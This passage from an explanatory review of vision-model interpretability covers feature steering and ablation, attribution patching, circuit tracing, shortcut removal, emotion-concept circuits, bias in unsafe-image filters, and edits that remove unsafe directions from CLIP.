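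Steering alone is worse than the usual method, but the two work well together. Descriptions from the top images tended to be better when they agreed with those from steering, so an auditor could use disagreement to pick out labels that need checking. The answers from steering do depend on the feature, since in a separate comparison on 1,000 features, steering had an AUC of 0.691, while random directions of the same length scored 0.439.

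Steering can also avoid mistakes caused by things that often appear together in images. For one feature, the top images led the model to describe a bird on a branch, while steering led it to describe branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. For 125 of these features in Gemma 3 (41.7 per cent), steering produced a description of a background, while the top images with active patches highlighted produced a description of an animal. These features were not a random sample, so the mistake is probably rarer overall. Hiding the inactive patches instead of highlighting the active ones reduced the number of such cases to 23, without any steering.

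Those scores measured how well the region matching a description overlapped with the patches where the feature fired. This works for a feature that represents branches and fires on them. But a correct description of a non-localised feature would get a low score, and hiding the inactive patches could hide the evidence that makes the feature fire.

The language model may also invent an answer. The two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described the blank image as a white space when shown it without steering, but the largest described a bird in flight. The largest also gave the best descriptions when steered, so choosing a better model does not remove this risk. An auditor should record the model's description of the unsteered image and distrust any label that resembles it.

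## How does a feature affect the model's decision?

A model can represent something without using it. Suppose the output stage computes a category's score as w · z, where z is the class token's final vector and w holds the learned weights for that category. Adding one unit of a feature with direction d to z changes the score by w · d. If w and d are perpendicular, the feature has no effect on the score at any strength. A chest X-ray model could therefore have a clear feature for drains that doesn't affect its pneumothorax score. An auditor has to test how the feature affects the answer as well as how the image affects the feature.

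Lim and colleagues found evidence of this gap when they compared CLIP with a version adapted to new tasks by MaPLe, a method that trains a few extra input tokens and leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged. On half of the categories in a collection of flower photographs, adaptation raised accuracy from 56.32 to 88.07 per cent, but the most active features hardly changed. On average, 10.81 features per category were highly active both before and after adaptation, while 0.01 became highly active and 0.01 stopped being so. CLIP had apparently already represented much of the necessary information without connecting it to the right flowers. Satellite images were the main exception, with 4.1 new highly active features per category.

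The comparison is crude because it counts the patches where a feature is active but ignores how strongly the feature activates. MaPLe also adds tokens to CLIP's text network, so part of the improvement may come from better vectors for the category names.

### Ablation and steering

The direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and run the rest of the model. Ablation switches it off, and steering turns it up or down. In *Inside the Visual Mind*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply both to a photograph of a waterbird against a land background. The model originally classified it as a landbird with 54 per cent confidence. When they set the features for "tree" and "rock" to zero, the answer changed to "waterbird" with 89 per cent confidence. When they instead raised those features from about 2.5 to 5, confidence in "landbird" rose to 94 per cent. The features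 for "bird" and "water" stayed the same, so the background features must have influenced the answer for this image.

Stevens and colleagues edited features in a bird classifier built on CLIP, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result, as RecSAEI does. Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay changed the answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. They also trained a linear model to label the content of each DINOv2 patch, then suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene. The labels of the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" or "water", while the other labels barely changed. Both results are more informative than a loss of accuracy because the new answers fit the feature labels. But they found these examples through an interactive tool and report mostly qualitative results, so it is unclear how often such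 edits fail.

Lim and colleagues ran a larger test on ImageNet. For each category, they ranked features by how many patches each was active in across the training images, then switched off the top features or kept only those. CLIP's accuracy was 68.25 per cent normally, 64.82 per cent when its vectors passed through the SAE with every feature on, and 0.1 per cent with every feature off, which is chance for 1,000 categories. Switching off a category's top features reduced accuracy sharply. Switching off random features, or those most common across the whole dataset, had little effect unless many were switched off. A feature can therefore be active in many images but contribute little to telling them apart.

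Keeping only a category's top features is a weaker test than switching them off. If the choice of features depends on the correct category, discarding the rest removes much of the evidence for rival categories, which makes the right answer easier to reach.

### Attribution patching

Ablating each of the 49,152 features in Lim and colleagues' SAE separately would take 49,152 runs for every image. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one forward and one backward pass:

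m(u) − m(u′) ≈ (∂m/∂u) × (u − u′)

Here u is the feature's activation, u′ is a reference value (such as zero or the feature's median over many images), and m is the output of interest (such as a category's score). The left side is the true effect of changing the activation from u to u′. The right side is the gradient times the change from the reference value. The two sides are equal if m is linear between u′ and u, and close if m is nearly linear.

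The estimate can be wrong when the slope changes between the feature's current value and zero. If the score is max(0, u − 2) and u is 5, the gradient is 1 and the estimated effect of setting u to zero is 5. The true effect is 3, because the score stops falling once u reaches 2. Backup features cause a different error. Suppose two features detect the same object with activations of 5 and 4, and the score equals the larger one. The estimate for the stronger feature is 5, but switching it off lowers the score by only 1, because the score then equals the other feature's activation of 4. Like any plain gradient, the estimate also misses a feature whose effect has levelled off.

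Even a good estimate of the change in score is not enough to tell whether the answer will change, because the top category can lose much of its lead and still rank first. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) gradually suppressed a church feature by weakening the final-layer weights that use it. Accuracy on churches stayed stable at first and then dropped sharply.

### The residual replacement model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, use attribution patching to trace a decision through a whole vision transformer. (This is not the Kim team that extended CaFE.) They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. They then built a graph whose nodes are the SAE features and each SAE's error, with links from each layer to the next. They averaged each feature over all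 tokens, which makes the graph small enough to read but discards where in the image the feature fired.

The importance of a link from feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

This estimates how much u affects the output m through d alone. The reference u′ is the feature's median activation across the dataset, and m is the category's score minus the average score of all categories.

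The method builds the circuit backwards, starting in the last layer with the k features that matter most to the category's score. In each earlier layer, it selects the k features with the largest total importance through their links to those already chosen. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, with k = 3, the early layers contained features for green. Features for round shapes appeared by layer 6 and for round fruit by layer 8, and layer 9 had a feature that fired only for Granny Smiths.

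Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the team adapted LibraGrad, a method that prunes and rescales some backward paths. They also reorganised the calculation so it takes a few seconds per image.

To evaluate a circuit, they ablate features by setting them to their medians and measure what happens to the score:

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m(C) is the score with only the circuit intact, m(G) the score with everything intact, and m(∅) the score with nothing intact. If these are 8, 10 and 2, the circuit's faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75 per cent. Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. A low value is good because it means little of the score remains without the circuit. The team therefore reports 100 per cent minus completeness.

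The causality metric measures the links between features in the circuit. The team ablates the circuit's features in one layer and measures the percentage drop in the activations of its features in later layers, so a drop from 4 to 3 counts as 25 per cent. The final figure is the average over layers and features.

The table gives the results on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. "ViT" is the model trained on labelled images, and the neuron circuits come from the same improved method, applied to neurons instead of features.

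| Measure (%) | Model | Random neurons | Neuron circuit | Random features | Feature circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | ViT | 24.9 | 61.4 | 30.2 | 94.1 |
| | DINOv2 | 24.7 | 42.8 | 27.5 | 85.1 |
| | CLIP | 25.0 | 32.4 | 27.0 | 82.3 |
| 100 − completeness | ViT | 81.0 | 94.2 | 78.1 | 99.6 |
| | DINOv2 | 82.6 | 94.4 | 90.1 | 99.8 |
| | CLIP | 87.7 | 95.4 | 84.4 | 99.7 |
| Causality | ViT | – | – | 35.6 | 54.5 |
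| | DINOv2 | – | – | 33.9 | 54.8 |
| | CLIP | – | – | 31.1 | 53.8 |

Feature circuits were far more faithful than neuron circuits, especially in CLIP. Much of the difference came from correcting the gradients, which raised CLIP's faithfulness from 52.2 to 82.3 per cent. Random circuits also scored between 78 and 90 per cent on completeness, which makes the completeness results less impressive. Each figure summarises circuits ranging from no features to all of them, so 94.1 per cent is not the faithfulness of a three-feature circuit like the one for the apple.

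Causality stayed near 54 per cent while faithfulness exceeded 80 per cent, which is possible because they measure different effects. Faithfulness measures how much of the category's score the chosen features together preserve. Causality measures how much activation the chosen features in later layers lose when those in one layer are removed, and on average they kept nearly half. Everything passes through the residual stream, so the remaining activation must come from features outside the circuit, the SAE's error, or constants in the network.

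A comparison in the paper's appendix also shows that circuits can match or exceed others on causality and still have low faithfulness. Circuits from Cross-Layer Attribution, which chooses units by their effect on later layers, had slightly higher causality than the paper's own circuits in two models and the same in DINOv2. But their faithfulness was only 56.3 per cent for ViT, 41.3 for DINOv2 and 36.7 for CLIP.

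The average includes very small circuits, whose removal cannot have much effect, so even a good method might not get close to 100, and the result does not mean that 46 per cent of the links are false. Still, the evidence that these features matter is stronger than the evidence that each one produces the next. The method also leaves out interactions between features, so the graph cannot show whether a later feature needs two earlier ones together or either one alone. An auditor could use the circuit to choose features for testing and ablate them to check any link that matters to the verdict.

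### Removing a shortcut

ImageNet's pictures of freight cars often include graffiti, and Kim, Kim and colleagues found a graffiti feature in the circuit for "freight car", along with features for containers and wheels. Using one image per category, they looked for such shortcuts in seven categories where earlier work had reported them, and ablated the features they found. They then measured how well the model's scores distinguished images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall ImageNet accuracy fell from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of a category, reached an AUC of 0.917.

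This is good evidence that the model used those features and that removing them did little damage elsewhere. But the researchers already knew which categories had shortcuts, and a person had to recognise the graffiti feature.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to find shortcuts automatically. They replace the SAE with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns sparse features from the input to each MLP and uses them to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The transcoder's weights then determine how strongly two features are connected, regardless of the image. Some strongly connected features almost never fire together, so the team multiplies the strength of each connection by how often its two features fire together.

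To check these connections, they ablated the ten most important features for each of 50 ImageNet categories. Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22 in CLIP, from 0.76 to 0.62 in DINO, and from 0.70 to 0.44 in a vision transformer trained on labels. When they ablated random features instead, accuracy was 0.66, 0.73 and 0.66, respectively. CLIP's rise from 0.60 to 0.66 suggests that differences of a few points mean little, but most of the drops from ablating the important features are much larger.

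The search method compares how strongly a feature is connected to a category with how often the feature appears in that category's images. If a feature is common but weakly connected, the model represents it but hardly uses it. A rare feature with a strong connection counts as a shortcut, as with graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. A feature that is both common and strongly connected counts as causal under this method.

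This last rule could fail badly on medical images. Drains appeared in 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set. If the model relied on a feature for drains, that feature would therefore be common and strongly connected, and the search would label it as legitimate evidence. Chen and colleagues combine three image collections to reduce such bias, but that helps only if the misleading cue is rarer in some of them.

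They also tested whether ablation can correct a biased classifier, using Waterbirds, a dataset in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. They found the features that mattered for images with each background and ablated those that mattered for only one background, assuming that features shared by both identify the bird. CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, compared with 0.53 when they used an SAE in the same way. Its accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 0.98 to 0.95. They did not report accuracy on landbirds on water. An edit that only made the model more likely to answer "waterbird" would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land and lower it on landbirds on water, so the results do not fully establish that the model stopped using the background.

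### Testing every connection

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) intervene on the model directly instead of estimating effects from gradients. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLPs instead of SAE features. For each category, they use pairs of images, an original and a copy in which software has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. They go through the connections one at a time, replacing the information each carries with that from the altered copy. If the category's score hardly changes, they remove the connection for good.

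The resulting circuits were about a tenth the size of equally accurate ones from the best gradient method, which averages gradients over several steps. In a standard vision transformer, keeping fewer than 10 per cent of the connections preserved nearly perfect accuracy on the target category. Plain attribution patching did little better than removing connections at random, which is a strong reason not to trust uncorrected gradients in a vision transformer. The faithfulness scores of the residual replacement model still hold, because Kim, Kim and colleagues corrected their gradients and measured faithfulness by actual ablation. However, smaller feature circuits than theirs may exist.

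Żukowska and colleagues also found that a category can have more than one circuit. When they repeated the search with different images of the same category, the overlap (connections in both circuits divided by connections in either) was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of equal size would therefore share 75 to 89 per cent of their connections. The team attributes the differences to redundancy. If either of two connections is enough, the search can remove whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes necessary. Some of the variation could also come from the choice of images. In both cases, a connection's absence from one circuit does not prove that the model never uses it.

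The method can miss shortcuts that rely on the background. Both images in a pair have the same background, so a connection that carries only background information makes no difference and is left out of the circuit. To find a circuit for chest drains, an auditor would need pairs that differ in the drain but show the same collapsed lung.

The team used this kind of pair to study typographic attacks, in which a misleading word written on an image makes CLIP name the wrong object. They found the connections that carried the text's effect and suppressed the direction the text added there. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. With text around the border, success fell from 39.5 to 3.1 per cent, but clean accuracy fell further, from 57.1 to 49.9 per cent. Because the team had set the strength of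 the edit to cut attacks by about 90 per cent, the small loss of accuracy in the first case is more informative than the drop in attacks. Editing random connections did not have the same effect.

Testing every connection takes much more computation than estimating effects with gradients, and a circuit of attention heads has no readable labels. Feature circuits are easier to interpret, so the two methods could complement each other.

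### When switching off a feature changes almost nothing

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that changing the image and changing the features gave very different results. The model was a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network rather than a vision transformer, and it identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the model's last stage, which represents the image as a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, and chose eight features that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear and cockpits. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most and either blurred that part of the image or switched off the feature.

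| Intervention | Drop in the correct category's score | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 1.5 |
| Blur the 3 by 3 region around it | 4.503 | 22.0 |
| Blur a random 3 by 3 region | 1.074 | 4.5 |
| Switch the feature off at that patch | 0.007 | 0 |
| Switch the feature off everywhere | 0.098 | 0 |

Blurring the relevant image regions changed 54 per cent of predictions for a feature that responded mainly to the fairings under the wings, and 4 per cent for one that responded to the landing gear of Boeing 737s. But switching off a single feature never changed a prediction.

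Sharma's explanation is that the evidence is spread over many features. Suppose ten features each add 1 point to the correct category's score, which is 5 points ahead of its nearest rival. Switching off one leaves a lead of 4, so the prediction stays the same. Blurring a region that supports six of them puts the rival ahead. The result for a single patch also arises because the network averages the 49 grid positions before it classifies the image. Switching off a feature at one position therefore changes the average by only a forty-ninth of the feature's value there.

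Redundancy can also produce the same result, because a backup feature may take over. In a possible example from Flovik, suppressing a ResNet-18's feature for tower-like shapes reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed it on churches, even though the feature often fired on both. Flovik suggests that the model can also recognise churches by features such as steeples and stained glass.

The SAE or the blurring could also be responsible. Sharma's SAE reproduced 99.78 per cent of the variance in the vectors, which is easier to achieve if many features are active at once and each carries a small share. Blurring produces unusual images and can remove several parts of the aircraft together, although the comparison with random regions controls for some of this. The eight features were also a small, hand-picked sample.

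Switching off features in groups would help separate these explanations. Suppose switching off either of two features lowers the score by 1. If the evidence is spread out and the effects add up, switching off both should lower it by 2. If each feature can compensate for the loss of the other, switching off both should lower it by more than 2. Sharma tested only single features and proposes testing groups in future work.

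An auditor of a chest X-ray model could switch off every feature that responds to tubes, separately erase the drains from the images, and compare how each change affects the pneumothorax score. If only erasing the drains lowers the score, the model is probably using drain information that those features do not capture.

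## What do emotional and sensitive concepts in vision models rest on?

Sadness and "unsafe content" have no definite shape or place in an image, unlike a chest drain, which an auditor can erase from an X-ray because it has both. A photograph can be sad because of a face, a coffin or an empty chair. A model that scores images for such concepts has to rely on visible things that tend to go with them, and an audit has to find out which ones.

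In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP that responded to an emotion in photographs of faces, in drawings and in written words. Later work has tried to trace how a model gets from pixels to such a concept.

### From fire to "angry"

Metonymy is the use of one thing to stand for something closely related, as when "the crown" stands for a monarchy. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, suspected that CLIP similarly recognises abstract concepts through related concrete ones, because its training captions contain far more concrete words than abstract ones. For example, it might recognise "angry" through fire and an upset face.

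They tested this on icons, which have little background to confuse the analysis. They chose the concepts from a database of words that people had rated for concreteness and imageability, which is how easily a word brings an image to mind. They kept words rated below 0.6 for concreteness and above 0.4 for imageability, both on scales from 0 to 1. This excluded "dog" as too concrete and "truth" as too hard to picture, but kept "chemistry", which test tubes can represent. The result was 1,355 concepts and 269,610 icons, or about 200 icons per concept.

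GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, listed words for what was visible in each concept's icons, then checked every icon against its concept's full list. It also recorded whether the icon showed each word as a visual property (such as a colour), an object, an abstract idea or written text. People rated the match between icons and their concepts at 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.85 for random pairings. Out of ten listed words per icon, they marked an average of 0.68 as missing, compared with 8.36 for random lists.

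To build the circuits, the team trained a separate transcoder, with 49,152 sparse features, to imitate each MLP in a CLIP model and a DINOv2 model. Replacing all 12 of CLIP's MLPs with transcoders lowered its accuracy at naming the concepts only from 74.3 to 72.9 per cent, so the transcoders approximate the model well on these icons.

The strength of the link from feature s to a later feature t is

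A(s → t) = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

where aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is the direction that s adds to the residual stream, and eₜ is the direction that t responds to. Only aₛ depends on the image. The team then starts from the concept's score, gives it a credit of 1, and passes this credit back through the links. If "fire" and "upset face" feed into "angry" with strengths of 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The team calls a feature's total credit its MassFlow. Negative links are left out, so the circuit shows what supports the answer but not what counts against it.

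The method names each feature with the words whose presence in a concept's icons best matches the feature's activation, then removes any words that don't apply to the current icon. The circuits are therefore readable partly because of how features are named. For example, a feature that responds to both red things and circles is named "red" on an icon without circles, and any feature in a circuit for "angry" can only be named after things seen in "angry" icons.

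The circuits the team traced for 3,000 icons had 162 features on average. Colours, shapes and other visual properties dominated in every layer, but objects, abstract ideas and text became more common in later ones. Some paths relied on objects throughout. One path to "merry" went through a feature for snowflakes and the colour white. On some paths, the features were closest in meaning to the final concept early on, and on some they moved away from it and then returned.

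CLIP used a different route for icons that consisted mainly of the concept's written name. In one example, the route led from black strokes through a lettering feature to "bang". DINOv2, which learned from images alone, showed much weaker text routes. As with typographic attacks, a printed word could determine a CLIP-based model's answer, so an auditor should test images that contain writing separately from those that don't.

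### Testing the circuits

Ding and colleagues asked annotators to judge 300 links between a high-MassFlow word and its concept, and 75 controls that paired a word with the wrong concept. Three people judged each link. Among the real links on which a majority agreed, the word had a specific relation to the concept in 74.6 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent of the controls. Metonymy accounted for 45.6 per cent, and in another 21.3 per cent the word named the concept or a type of it.

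These controls are fairly easy to beat. A designer who draws an "angry" icon chooses nearly everything in it to express anger, so almost any visible item would fit the concept better than a random one. A harder test would compare high-MassFlow words with low-MassFlow words from the same icon.

The team also checked whether the circuits reflect which words appear together in CLIP's training captions. For each concept, they compared the MassFlow of concrete words with how strongly those words were associated with the concept in the captions. The average correlation was only 0.07, and almost none of the individual correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Ding and colleagues conclude that the circuits come from how the model organises images and meanings rather than from caption statistics. But captions often omit what is obvious in the image. Someone who captions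 a red, scowling face "angry" has no need to write "red", yet CLIP can still learn the association from the image. The result is therefore evidence that the circuits don't come from word pairs in captions, but CLIP could still have learned them from images paired with captions.

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which the team added random noise to the contributions of the circuit's features, starting with the most important paths. Disturbing features that carried half the MassFlow cut the probability of the right label about sevenfold. At the strongest noise level, disturbing the same number of random features outside the circuit changed the probability by less than 1 per cent. This may be a weak comparison, because about 95 per cent of features are inactive on any given icon. Active features from outside the circuit would have been a better choice.

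The circuit alone isn't enough to produce the answer. When the team kept only the circuit, the concept's score was close to what it was with everything disturbed. The score recovered to 98 per cent of its original value once they also restored the 4 per cent of outside features with the highest activations. If that means 4 per cent of all outside features, it is about 24,000 features, or most of those active on a typical icon. But restoring the same share did not help when a random circuit replaced the real one, so the real circuit seems necessary.

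All of this evidence comes from icons, which artists design to be understood at a glance. A photograph of an angry person rarely contains fire, and its background, lighting and bystanders could also influence the score. Icons also follow the conventions of particular cultures. The study shows that a vision transformer can use concrete stand-ins for an abstract concept, but an auditor of an emotion classifier would need to repeat the search for stand-ins on the kind of photographs the classifier will process.

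Someone can also plant a stand-in, such as an icon that makes a task look urgent. In an example by Ding and colleagues, a vision-language model had to choose the most urgent task from a list. It chose a security flaw when the list had no icons, but chose a routine code clean-up when that task had a red alarm icon. This is a single constructed case, and the team did not trace the circuit behind it.

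### Pallbearers and sadness

*Decoding Emotion in Vision-Language Models*, an undated blog post, looks for emotion features in photographs. It uses an SAE with 262,144 features, trained on the vectors that a vision-language model produces for 210 million Reddit images. To find features for an emotion, it averages feature activations over all images with that label in EMOTIC, a collection of about 23,000 images labelled with 26 emotions.

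The top feature for sadness responded to American pallbearers carrying veterans' caskets. The others responded to Ghana's "dancing pallbearers" (a popular internet joke), obituary photographs, African animals fighting, and pallbearers from other countries. Some of the features for peace responded to people tanning their legs on a beach, priests giving sermons, and bicycles. The author concludes that the features reflect cultural signs, with a bias towards Western ones.

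A companion post, *Interpretable Emotional Intelligence*, reports a similar pattern for gender. The top features for "esteem" included male politicians, male chief executives, and groups of men from television comedies. The top three for "disapproval" all showed women. When the author subtracted a "male" direction from "esteem", a search returned different images.

This is weak evidence about how a model recognises emotion. One person named the features from their top images, and nobody tested whether removing a coffin lowers the sadness score. The label "sadness" may overstate what the feature detects, as "Despair" may for a feature that fires on spilled pills and a frown. The sadness feature seems to respond to people carrying coffins even when the mood is comic, as with the dancing pallbearers. A general feature for people carrying a large box might also look like a pallbearer feature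 if Reddit has many pictures of funerals. The author acknowledges examining only the top five features, and says the gender bias could come from the model, EMOTIC or Reddit.

The posts are still a useful source of hypotheses that auditors can test. For example, an auditor can use a few hundred edited photographs to check whether an emotion classifier scores funerals as sad regardless of the mourners' expressions.

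### Does a face show what a person feels?

Suppose an audit found that a model's "sad" score depended entirely on frowns and tears, and not at all on coffins or gender. We still wouldn't know whether a person with a high score is sad, because that requires evidence about people, which no analysis of the model can provide.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence on whether people reliably make a certain face when they feel a certain emotion, and whether that face is specific to the emotion. They found that people scowl when angry, and smile when happy, more often than chance. But the way people express an emotion varies a lot between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same face can go with several emotions or with none, as when someone scowls because they are concentrating.

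A scowl can therefore be a poor sign of anger even if angry people scowl more than others. Suppose that 5 per cent of the people in an office are angry, and that 30 per cent of angry people scowl, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. The probability that a scowling person is angry is

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.14

so a model that detects every scowl perfectly would be wrong about anger six times out of seven.

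Others think expressions carry more information than this. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Cowen, Sauter and colleagues replied that research on six basic emotions misses much of what people convey, because there are many more emotions and people also express them with their voices and bodies. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 facial expressions occurred in similar contexts around the world. But the network that recognised the expressions had learned from people's judgements of faces, and nobody measured what the people in the videos felt. The study is good evidence that certain expressions go with certain situations, but it does not establish that a single photograph reveals a person's feelings.

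EMOTIC's labels have the same limitation, because they come from people who looked at the photographs. A model could match these labels perfectly and still only predict what an onlooker would say. That may be enough for sorting stock photographs, but not for deciding whether an employee is angry. The EU has banned some uses of emotion recognition.

### Who gets flagged as unsafe?

Unsafe-image filters, often called NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers, don't have to identify what the person in the picture feels, but people disagree about what counts as unsafe. In *VMODA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that standards differ between regions, cultures and communities, and they found inconsistent or disputed labels in five public test collections.

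*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three filters on photographs of people that it treated as safe. The photographs came from GCC, a collection of captioned images from the web, and MSCOCO, which mostly shows everyday scenes. The first filter, NSFW-CNN, is a convolutional network. CLIP-classifier feeds the image vector from a CLIP vision transformer into a small trained network. CLIP-distance compares the same kind of vector with the text vectors of 17 undisclosed concepts and flags the image if any is close enough. The table gives the percentage of images wrongly flagged.

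| Filter | Images | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | GCC | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| | MSCOCO | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| CLIP-classifier | GCC | 18.5 | 0.7 |
| | MSCOCO | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| CLIP-distance | GCC | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| | MSCOCO | 1.2 | 1.2 |

CLIP-classifier's errors are closely tied to people, and above all to women. It flagged only one of 11,685 images without people. On GCC, it flagged 8.4 per cent of images of people with lighter skin and 1.9 per cent of those of people with darker skin. It flagged 12.3 per cent of images of people aged 15 to 29, compared with 3.5 per cent for ages 30 to 64. The audit looked at each attribute separately, so part of the age gap could be due to a higher share of women among the younger people. Some of the GCC images may also have been borderline, because the collection was gathered from the web with little control.

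We can't tell from the error rates which cue the classifier uses. It could be bare skin, since photographs of women on the web might show more of it. Leu and colleagues tested this by hiding random parts of each image and measuring the change in the CLIP classifier's score. In almost every picture they examined, the face mattered most. In one, it was a woman's face, although the man beside her had much more exposed skin. The face is therefore a likely cue, but a more direct test would be to replace a woman's face with a man's and leave the body and clothes unchanged.

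CLIP-distance made different mistakes. It flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, probably because some of its 17 concepts involve similar shapes. More photographs of clothed women would not fix these errors.

The audit measured only false alarms, because reliable collections of unsafe images are scarce and downloading them raises ethical problems. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three filters with human labels on 400 generated images, some safe and some unsafe. CLIP-distance, which appears to be the checker supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion, agreed with the labels 59.0 per cent of the time. The best of the three, Moderation API, agreed 89.2 per cent of the time.

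CLIP-classifier also still seems to be in use. LAION, the organisation behind several large image collections, supplied it. NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.nsfw*, a documentation page for data-filtering software, describes a filter of the same design and links to LAION's detector.

Tests on art show why a filter's false alarms and misses have to be measured together. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three other filters, all convolutional, and counted all art as safe. The filters flagged 34.7, 47.9 and 21.5 per cent of 143 artworks that online platforms had censored, and 8.0, 35.8 and 7.4 per cent of 3,173 nudes from the WikiArt collection. The third filter flagged the least art, but it also caught only 72.2 per cent of pornographic images, while the other two caught about 95 per cent. It flagged nudity less often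 in general and was not better at recognising art.

Two of the three filters flagged female nudes in WikiArt significantly more often than male ones (8.3 against 5.5 per cent, and 7.7 against 4.5 per cent). Riccio and colleagues also compared the five censored works that all three filters flagged with the 55 that none flagged. The flagged works were no more explicit, but the body tended to be nearer the centre, with fewer other things around it. Five works are too few to show that the filters rely on these features, but an experiment could move the body off-centre and test whether the score falls.

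Even a filter that correctly identified everything shown in an image could not fully separate art from pornography. The dictionary definition of pornography that Riccio and colleagues quote depends on whether the maker intended to arouse the viewer, and that intention isn't visible in the image.

### Removing unsafe directions from CLIP

Developers could try to remove unsafe content from CLIP itself instead of repairing each filter. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing the model's weights. Its method, SITH, needs no unsafe images, which are hard to collect and study.

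Each attention head has a matrix W that determines what it copies from one token to another. SITH splits this matrix into simple parts using singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If a token has the vector x, part i measures how much of the direction uᵢ the token contains and writes the direction vᵢ with strength σᵢ(x · uᵢ), so a larger σᵢ makes the output stronger. SITH then uses CLIP's text vectors to describe each vᵢ as a combination of a few words. It described one direction as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

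The last four layers of the CLIP model have 4,096 such directions. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, used the descriptions to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each direction related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images or illegal activity. The team removed directions rated 4 or 5 by setting σᵢ to 0. For those rated 3, they set σᵢ to −1, so the head writes the opposite direction.

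They tested the edited model on ViSU, a collection of matching safe and unsafe images and captions. Given an unsafe query, the model should retrieve the safe counterpart. The right safe image was among the top ten results for 29.5 per cent of unsafe captions, up from 29.3 per cent. The right safe caption was among the top ten for 40.4 per cent of unsafe images, up from 38.9 per cent. Results for safe queries hardly changed, moving from 75.1 to 74.5 per cent for captions and from 77.0 to 77.3 per cent for images.

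The edit has small side effects and a small benefit. ViSU's test set has 5,000 examples, so the first gain amounts to about ten queries. Gentile and colleagues did not compare the edit with removing random directions in this test, but they did for Waterbirds, where SITH raised accuracy on the worst group of images from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent and random removal lowered it to 45.1. The method can therefore work well when the unwanted cue is a background. Unsafe content may be harder because much of it consists of ordinary things in a harmful combination, such as a gun next to a child, but nobody has tested this explanation. The edit also does not change CLIP's text network, so an unsafe caption keeps its full meaning.

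Retraining has a much larger effect but also lowers accuracy much more. Safe-CLIP, an earlier method, trains the model to treat each unsafe image or caption like a fixed safe one. Some of these pairs fit badly, such as a gun on a table next to a child paired with a cake next to some fruit. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) instead matches each unsafe caption with the safe caption closest in meaning, in this case a child sitting at a table with food. The table compares average accuracy on 11 image collections with the share of results that were unsafe when the query was unsafe. The unsafe images come from NudeNet, a collection of nude photographs.

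| Model | Accuracy (%) | Unsafe captions retrieved (%) | Unsafe images retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3 | 94.1 | 99.6 |
| Retrained on safe data only | 67.3 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 13.0 | 43.1 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2 | 10.7 | 27.0 |

SafeR-CLIP lost 14.1 points of accuracy. Retraining on safe data alone lost 7.0 points, so about half of the loss may come from retraining itself and the rest from moving the unsafe content.

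Neither kind of edit is a good way to repair a filter, because a filter has to recognise unsafe images to flag them. A model that treats a nude photograph like a safe one has lost the information the filter needs. Both kinds of edit suit image search and generation, where the aim is to avoid returning unsafe content.

### How the cue changes the repair

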